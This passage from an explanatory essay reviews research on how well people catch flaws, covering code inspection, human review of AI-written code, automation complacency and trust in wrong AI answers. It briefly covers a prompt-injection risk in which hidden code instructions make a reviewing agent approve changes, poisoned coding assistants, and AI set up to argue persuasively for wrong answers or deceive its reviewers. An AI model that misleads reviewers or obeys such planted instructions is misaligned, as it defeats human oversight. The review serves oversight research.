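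Spreadsheets are simpler, and people find more of the errors in them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko had students inspect a small spreadsheet with seeded errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Although the students could check the formulas one at a time, individuals found only 63% of the errors, and groups found 83%.

### What improves detection

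Porter and colleagues describe an IBM study in which 106 teams inspected the same program. Teams that covered fewer than 125 statements an hour found significantly more flaws, and so did teams that prepared for longer. Pace wasn't assigned at random, though, so more conscientious teams may simply have worked more slowly and also found more flaws.

The evidence on reading methods is stronger because it comes from experiments. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and a colleague divided 48 graduate students into teams of three and gave them requirements documents to check. Some students read however they liked, some had a checklist, and some had a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of flaw. Teams whose members had different scenarios found the most flaws. They found more of the flaws their scenarios covered and no fewer of the others. Teams with checklists did no better than teams that read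 however they liked.

Laitenberger and colleagues got a similar result with the Bosch professionals. In each pair, one developer read the code as an analyst and the other as a tester. Both had to write something as they read, such as a description of what the code did or a set of test cases, which makes it harder to skim. These pairs found roughly 9 to 15 percentage points more of the flaws than pairs with checklists. The researchers suggest that checklists direct attention to the kinds of flaw people have found before and rarely explain how to answer the questions they contain.

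Training may help too. Stan Rifkin and Lionel Deimel gave one group of 30 to 35 developers a day and a half of instruction in reading programs, and customers then reported 90% fewer flaws. Two other groups without this training saw no change. The effect is much larger than the one Schroter found among scientific reviewers, but it comes from a single group.

A second reviewer helps, but the benefit of adding more is less clear. At Lucent, Porter and colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection. They stopped using one reviewer in a single session because this found too few defects. Four reviewers took more staff time than two but found no more defects per thousand lines of code. The researchers couldn't calculate detection rates because they didn't know how many defects the code contained.

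Reviewers seem to find the most flaws when they work separately. In Myers's *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, the most effective methods had two people test the program independently and then pool their findings. Votta found that meetings turned up only about 5% of the errors in 13 design inspections at AT&T, though Fagan had expected them to turn up most. At Lucent the figure was about 30%, which seems to support Fagan. To find out why the figures differed, Porter and colleagues asked 21 graduate students to inspect documents and then either hold a meeting or read alone a second time. Those who read alone again found more new flaws in the second round and more flaws overall. So at least some of the benefit people credit to meetings may come from spending more time on the work.

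Meetings help filter out false alarms. At Lucent, teams dropped about a quarter of the issues that individuals had raised. In the experiment with scenarios, however, teams also lost about as many real flaws as they gained by meeting, because some flaws that reviewers had noticed on their own never made it into the team's report.

### The case for ending human code review

Some researchers conclude from results like these that people should stop reviewing most code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents (AI systems that write, run and repair software on their own) can now do everything human reviewers do, faster and more cheaply. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and an earlier study at Microsoft concluded that reviews mostly fail to catch deep errors. Monperrus especially criticises requiring people to approve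 code written by agents, because as the amount of code grows, people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. The review then delays the work and gives the organisation a false sense of security. Monperrus would have a separate agent review the code, and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

The inspection experiments support the first half of this argument, since even experienced reviewers missed many flaws in short pieces of code. Monperrus relies on existing studies to answer the separate question of whether agents miss less. The main one is SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems reported by users, and the best agents now solve more than 80% of them. But these agents are given a report of the problem, while reviewers have to notice it themselves. Monperrus also cites research in which AI review comments were about as good as those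 of trained people, but matching people is a modest achievement if they miss half the flaws.

Monperrus answers several objections in the same paper. An agent may approve a change without reporting its uncertainty, so Monperrus proposes training agents to report it and requiring several agents to agree. An attacker could hide instructions in the code that tell the agent to approve it, and Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem. An agent may also miss the kind of vulnerability that a similar model tends to write, which is the objection closest to the inspection research. Monperrus would use specialised models for security reviews. Agreement among several agents is reassuring only if they tend to miss different flaws, for the same reason that capture–recapture fails when two reviewers find the same flaws hard to detect.

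The case for keeping a human reviewer also depends on this overlap. A person who catches only a third of the flaws is still valuable if the agents would have missed most of that third, but nearly useless if they would have caught all of it. Monperrus expects the number of flaws that only a person would catch to shrink as agents improve, but does not measure it. Monperrus would still keep people in charge of high-risk changes, new architectures and decisions for which somebody must be legally accountable. Approving a powerful AI's plan would fall into at least the first group.

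## Whether programmers catch flaws in code written by AI

Programmers who work with AI miss many flaws in the code it gives them and are often confident in that code. In the two experiments with the clearest counts of missed flaws, detection rates were about 40% to 50%. People working alone find a similar share of flaws in other people's code, so these figures don't show that flaws are harder to catch when an AI wrote the code.

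### Whether AI assistants lead to less secure code

The first experiments tested whether people write less secure programs when an AI helps them, rather than how well they review finished code. In the founding study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 people an AI assistant and 14 people none. Most were university students. Everyone had up to two hours to solve the same short problems and could search the web. People with the assistant typed a request, read the code that came back and copied whatever they wanted into their answer. The researchers then judged whether each answer was secure.

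| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify the sender (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The AI group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues controlled for participants' experience and corrected for testing five tasks, no single task showed a significant difference. The difference across all tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). They also write that 7% of the control group wrote database code that allowed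 SQL injection, against 36% of the AI group, but their results table lists 21% for the control group.

On the signing task, the assistant often chose software libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant received such code, added a missing line, wrote some tests that checked only whether the code worked, saw them pass and submitted the answer. On the folder task, the assistant's code typically checked that a file's address began with the name of the permitted folder. An attacker can get around this check with a link inside the folder that leads somewhere else. The people who prevented this either already knew about the problem or found it by searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched less.

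On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Within the AI group, those who gave secure answers trusted the assistant less. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those who gave insecure answers. The gap was similar on the signing task, but only one person in the AI group gave a secure answer there.

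Security knowledge, rather than distrust, may have protected these participants. People who know more about security have better reasons to distrust the assistant's code, but they are also better able to repair it. On the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, while the others copied 22%. In the AI group, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

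*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. The researchers gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in the language C. Half of the students had an AI assistant that suggested the next few lines as they typed. The researchers then spent 66 person-hours looking for security bugs. In code that compiled, students with the assistant produced severe bugs at a rate per line at most 10% higher than the other students, and their average rate was lower.

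This result depends partly on counting bugs per line, because the students with the assistant also wrote more lines. They had 2.21 severe bugs per function, compared with 2.09 for the students without it. The assistant's suggestions made up about a third of their code and contained about a third of its bugs, so the suggested code had roughly as many bugs per line as the code the students wrote themselves.

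The students accepted some bad suggestions. One second-year student accepted code that copied an item's name into a fixed amount of memory without checking the name's length. The code passed the researchers' tests, but a long name would have overwritten whatever came next in memory. The maximum length was at the top of the file the student was editing, so the student probably overlooked the flaw. Sandoval and colleagues concluded that people didn't use the time they saved to fix bugs.

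Several differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree:

- Sandoval's students had two weeks and a set of tests, while Perry's participants had two hours and wrote their own tests.
- Sandoval's assistant offered short completions inside code the student was already writing. Perry's could supply a whole answer, which people could paste in without having thought about the problem.
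- Several of Perry's tasks depended on specialist knowledge, such as which cryptographic library is safe. The C program mostly required careful handling of memory.
- Perry's assistant was bad at C and often answered in another language. Nobody copied its output directly on the C task, which was also the only task on which the AI group did no worse.

Neither study tested these explanations, and chance is another possibility because both samples were small. Both studies used OpenAI models that developers replaced long ago, codex-davinci-002 in Perry's and the weaker code-cushman-001 in Sandoval's. The results still help show how people treat an assistant's suggestions, but are a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities a current model would suggest.

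Later experiments haven't reproduced the large gap. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 people through a freelancing website, most of them working developers, to build part of a web application with user accounts, and told them all to pay attention to security. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. The security of the three groups' code didn't differ significantly, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code whichever group they were in. The sample gave Jost and colleagues an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the assistant may still have had a small one. They also describe an experiment by Asare and colleagues in which 25 people wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems when they had GitHub's assistant, Copilot.

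The reassuring results come from assistants that nobody had tampered with. In a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues, 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code when their AI tool had been poisoned to suggest it. This is closer to the case that worries Yudkowsky and Leike, in which someone or something has designed the work to fool the reviewer.

None of these studies provides a detection rate. Participants received different suggestions, some of them without flaws, and anyone who saw only those had nothing to catch. To measure detection, experimenters have to control what the AI produces.

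### An agent that seems to have finished the job

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills worked with a coding agent that wrote code directly into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand in each task. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

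Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect that passed the checks in another, and had an obvious defect that failed the checks in the third. Between rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had done.

One of the silent defects was in a program for a gym's timetable. The program had to merge overlapping classes in the same room into a single block of time, but the agent's code also merged classes when one started exactly as the other ended. For example, it would combine a 9:00 to 10:00 class and a 10:00 to 11:00 class into one block from 9:00 to 11:00, when it should have listed them separately.

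Most of the obvious tests don't reveal this. Both versions correctly merge the two classes if the second starts at 9:30 and keep them apart if it starts at 10:30. The difference is a single character (`<=` instead of `<`), and only a test in which one class starts exactly when another ends exposes it. Just one of the 12 people given this defect fixed it, while nine of 12 fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, perhaps because anyone who reads "refunds" in the requirements is likely to try one.

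Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues also reconstructed what participants typed and ran to see how far they got in each task.

| Furthest point reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
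| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never saw anything that would have revealed the defect. Most of these defects seem to have been overlooked rather than too hard to understand, because someone who can read Python can understand that a class ending at 10:00 doesn't overlap with one starting at 10:00. But knowing which test to run is also a skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

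The second round also suggests that people missed defects mainly because they overlooked them. Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, but the share of tasks in which people recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, so their checks had become better targeted. Participants can't have learned much Python between rounds, but they had practised the format and discovered that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Reviewers who expect traps may do better than those who have approved hundreds of sound changes in a row.

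Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling which code was defective. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second round, average confidence was 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they hadn't. Asking reviewers to report their doubts would therefore have revealed few of these failures.

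Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether people caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. The longer time may include repairing the defect, which only people who found it could do, so the difference doesn't show that the others would have caught it with five more minutes.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. When a silent defect came right after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed the checks, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds up, people may be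 less careful when they review the work of reliable planners, because they would rarely see a visible failure.

The experiment has two other limits. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants damaged code that was already correct, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They planted the defects themselves instead of using mistakes an agent had naturally made.

### Checking what the code is supposed to do

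*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides both missing pieces. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition a program's result must meet and raises an error if the result doesn't meet it. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems write assertions so that people can check a short statement of what the code should do instead of reading all of it. This could answer Wentworth's objection that customers would have to write their requirements in a formal language, but only if people notice when the AI has stated the requirements wrongly.

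Kaufman and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each and asked them whether an assertion written for each function by an older OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) was correct. The incorrect assertions were the models' own mistakes. In one example from the paper, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The model's assertion was supposed to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it would ignore two 5s in a list even though they are as close as two numbers can be.

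The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the right ones (the false alarm rate), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Their d′ was about 0.62, compared with 1.13 for the teachers who judged the videos. If 10% of a large set of assertions were wrong, 7.1% of those approved after review at these rates would still be wrong, and the reviewers would have rejected about a quarter of the right ones.

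As in the gym experiment, confidence was no guide, averaging about 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong assertions. Ten programmers thought aloud while they worked, and many compared each part of the assertion with the matching words in the function's description. That method works badly when every part has a match and the mistake is in the logic. AI-written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. People who saw a bad explanation were less accurate than people who saw a good one, and more confident than people who saw none.

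### How much review agents' code gets in practice

Outside the laboratory, developers can choose not to check AI-generated code. Most of the field evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers share code. A developer or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, and others can review it before someone merges it into the project.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' pull requests over time. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of them without any human review on record. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for pull requests written by people. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent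 review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation under a growing workload. The reviewers might instead have learned which jobs to give an agent, in which case a higher approval rate would be justified. Approval rates can't distinguish between these explanations without independent evidence of the code's quality.

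Other AI systems do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of agent-written pull requests that received any review were reviewed only by AI agents. People took part in the other 42%, compared with 47% for pull requests written by people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 364 agent-written pull requests that developers had merged. In 79% of them, they found no sign that a person had requested or made changes, though people may still have read the code without leaving a trace.

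The amount of review also varies greatly between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Review records existed for 51% of the pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent but only 5% of those by OpenAI's Codex, an agent much newer than the models in the early experiments. But developers reversed 6.1% of Codex's merged changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent.

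Codex's figure could be low because its code was good, because its tasks were easy, or because nobody noticed the flaws. A count of reversals, like Fagan's count of errors, includes only flaws that somebody eventually found.

### What AI authorship adds

The detection rates in the experiments with AI are within the range for code inspection. Dissanayake's participants fixed 39% of the silent defects and Kaufman's programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions, while the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment found about half of the flaws in programs written without AI. But the people, programs and flaws differed between the experiments, so AI authorship could still moderately raise or lower detection rates.

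Two experiments tested whether reviewers read code differently if they think an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the same passage for longer when it had the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes moved in equally short steps with and without the label, which suggests that they read equally thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them.

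Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 engineers at Microsoft to review four pieces of code. A sentence above each piece said whether its author had used AI. This disclosure had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code or on how many comments they wrote. Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves. In an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, reviewers had rated engineers who used AI as less competent, but almost all of that difference came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

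Butler and colleagues found that engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when its supposed author had a senior job title. Reviewers might also rate code more highly when it comes from an AI with a strong reputation, though the study didn't test this. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues don't report how many the engineers found.

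The other possible effect is that AI makes different mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, and there is some evidence that it does. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that code from three AI models was simpler and more repetitive than people's code but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. In Kraishan's data from real projects, however, an automatic search found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The two studies covered different models and tasks, and developers may give agents safer jobs or discard the agents' worst code before proposing it.

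Even if AI makes different mistakes from people when writing code, those mistakes aren't necessarily harder to spot. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 9% of the defects that human reviewers reported in agents' code were logic errors, compared with 16% in people's code. Agents may make fewer such errors, or reviewers may miss more of them, but a count of reported defects doesn't show which.

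No published experiment appears to measure whether people catch fewer flaws in AI-written code than in human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the evidence on how approval decisions differ between the two as limited. Perry and Sandoval had control groups without AI, but they compared the programs people wrote, not how well those people found flaws in a given program. A direct test would ask reviewers to judge programs that do the same job, some written by people and some by AI, each with the mistakes its author naturally made. Reviewers would not know who wrote which, and the researchers would score both missed flaws and false alarms. Such a test is becoming harder to set up because people and AI now often write and edit the same piece of code together, as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out.

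## Whether people notice wrong answers to questions they cannot answer themselves

People often miss the mistakes of a machine that usually works. Psychologists showed this long before chatbots, mostly by studying people who operate automated equipment. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

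In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that this complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. Someone whose only job is to review plans might therefore be less prone to it than a manager who approves plans between meetings.

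The people in the 1993 experiment could read the gauges, so they could have caught the faults they missed by looking more carefully. Looking more carefully helps less when people don't know the answer to a question. They can still say "I don't know", and Leike's rule that people should discard AI research they can't rigorously evaluate depends on them saying so.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

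Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see an answer from an AI model called Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in written text, and the model's answers were almost always wrong. One of its wrong answers was that Monica in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives a Fiat 500, when she drives a Toyota Aygo.

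In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined.

In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared next to each question whether or not people wanted it. Of the five experiments, this one is closest to the position of a reviewer, who receives an answer and has to decide what to do with it. The table shows what happened to the questions. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

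| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Across the three experiments that scored correctness, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. So on about 18 questions in every 100, someone who would have been right alone gave a wrong answer when they had the AI. Some of those right answers would have been lucky guesses, but in the other cases people had the knowledge to reject the AI's answer and didn't use it. Many of the remaining errors were unrecognised flaws, because someone who has never seen the film can't tell that the Fiat is wrong.

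That person knows they haven't seen the film, but the AI's answer seems to have made this matter less to them. In one of the experiments, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

Having money at stake helped modestly. In the final experiment, it doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's answer, from 7% to 14%, and raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 1% to 7%. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, they did so less often if money was at stake (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, in one experiment). Money had a similar, modest effect on how often people said "I don't know" with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase when the AI was available.

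These results suggest that Leike's rule would work poorly if reviewers had to apply it by intuition. An organisation could instead require reviewers to show how they checked each answer, but no participants in these experiments had to do that.

The AI in these experiments was also nearly always wrong, which is unusual. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models answered most of the same questions correctly, so trusting one of those would have been reasonable. They did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

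### Doubting a claim without doubting its source

A reviewer who can't judge an answer might still judge the AI that gave it, by remembering how often it has been wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The questions were so hard that participants did about as well as if they had guessed.

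Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's initial answer, whether that was right or wrong. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about.

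In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded 95% of participants if it had been right in all four earlier ones, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the assistant persuaded 90% of them after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

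The conversations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The third experiment gave the assistant a harder task. It argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time talked 48% of people out of their correct answer, and one that had been right every time talked 38% out of it, a difference that may be due to chance. With feedback, the assistant that had been wrong persuaded 21%, and the one that had been right persuaded 67%.

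People noticed many of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback who initially disagreed with the assistant still rejected its answer 52% of the time when it was wrong and 19% of the time when it was right. That gives a d′ of about 0.93, higher than for Kaufman's programmers but lower than for the teachers who judged videos. Yet in the last conversation they trusted the consistently wrong assistant at least as much as other participants trusted the consistently right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

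This ability to spot false claims depended on people already having a firm view. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that for people who were 90% confident in their own answer, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point, so people who were unsure of the answer could barely tell good arguments from bad ones. Confidence was also an unreliable sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

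Like the participants who got no feedback, reviewers of plans will often have none, because they have to decide before anyone carries the plan out. The small steps in Drexler's design would give them some feedback, but only on flaws that show up early.

Feedback can also fail to show people why an assistant is wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had learned that the assistant was always wrong rated "it made errors" and "someone had told it to mislead" as about equally likely explanations, though the second was true. A reviewer who mistakes a deceptive Planner for an error-prone one may ask it to try again.

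### Answers that people had the skill to check

People also miss errors in work they are able to check, so the failures so far may not come only from asking people about things they don't know. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball must cost 5 cents. Anyone who can add can check an answer to this puzzle, though solving it takes some thought.

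In the first study, 359 people came to a university laboratory, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The difference between the last two figures is 0.81 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which researchers usually call 0.8 large. Across all of Shaw and Nave's studies, with 1,372 people, it was 0.82.

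These figures include people who had the chatbot but ignored it. Those who consulted it rejected its wrong answers 20% of the time and its right answers 7% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.62, the same as for Kaufman's programmers. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points. It raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, averaged over the puzzles where it was right and those where it was wrong. People could probably have found most of the flaws they missed, since a little arithmetic would have exposed them.

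Professional skill doesn't solve the problem either. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Samia Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. When 12 programmers compared some of ChatGPT's answers with answers by people, they overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They were better at catching errors they could easily verify than those that required running code or reading documentation. The sample is small and the chatbot is long out of date, but the pattern resembles the one in Dissanayake's experiment, where most people who missed a defect had never run the test that would have revealed it.

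Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to deal with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. That is a detection rate of 25% to 35%, lower than in most of the code experiments. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because a physician might notice an error and think it too minor to correct.

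These physicians routinely answer patients' questions, so they probably missed many errors that they would have recognised if someone had pointed them out. It is unclear from their edits alone which errors those were. Warning reviewers and letting them look again, as Braz did, would help to identify them.

### What people went by instead

People who don't check an answer have to rely on other signs that it is right. Kabir's programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, and said they did so because the answers were thorough and well written. Ibrahim and colleagues list other features that people take as signs of reliability, including citations, a clear structure and a confident tone. A language model can produce all of these features just as easily when it is wrong. Training on human approval may even strengthen these features if raters reward them.

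The AI's certainty is another cue, but an imperfect one, because AI systems are sometimes certain when they are wrong. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received advice from an AI and rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. They were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both differences are small, and people were fairly confident in every condition.

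In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested how much explanations add to an answer by showing some participants only a one-line message with the assistant's answer. This changed the minds of 17% of people on the last question, while a conversation changed the minds of 42%. But the conversations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the earlier questions, participants without feedback accepted 25% of the right one-line answers and 32% of the wrong ones, whereas those who had a conversation accepted far more right answers than wrong ones. Arguments therefore gave people with a firm view something to test, but also made the assistant more persuasive when it was wrong.

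The evidence about length is weaker. In Jones's fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The AI advisers' messages were about four times as long, but they also contained far more mathematics and more flattery, so length may not be the reason. The number of messages in a conversation made no difference.

Flattery was the only tactic in the assistant's opening message that was associated with greater success, but Jones and colleagues didn't assign it at random, so it may not have caused the success. Appeals to authority were associated with failure in some of their analyses, which suggests that people aren't fooled by every sign of expertise.

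### Whether low stakes explain the failures

Most of these participants had little reason to care about the answers. Jones and colleagues paid nobody for accuracy, and most of their participants were students. The people who answered questions about films earned a basic fee of 30 pence. Someone who would lose their job for approving a wrong answer might be much more careful.

The payments in Marcoccia's experiments were too small to settle this. Based on the figures in the table, people who saw the AI's answer lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, while people without the AI lost about 4 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question. If a penalty this small doubled the number of right answers, a larger one might increase it further.

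In Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%). They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, with a d′ of about 1.2 compared with 0.3 for the others.

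This is the best evidence for the objection, but the study can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, and Jones's results suggest that feedback may have been important. Even with both money and feedback, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 58% of the time. Time pressure doesn't fully explain the failures either. In another of Shaw and Nave's studies, people without a time limit followed 75% of the wrong answers, about the same share as people who had 30 seconds per puzzle.

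In one experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, though much less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

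No patient's health depended on those ratings, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. The clinicians' false approval rate was well below the rates in most of the experiments, so the objection is partly right.

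But clinicians learn to read electrocardiograms themselves, and taking care helps most when people know what to look for. Someone who has never seen the film gains nothing from studying the AI's answer more closely, and can only admit to not knowing. In Marcoccia's final experiment, people who saw the AI's answer admitted to not knowing on only 6 more questions in every 100 when money was at stake.

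## Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to see

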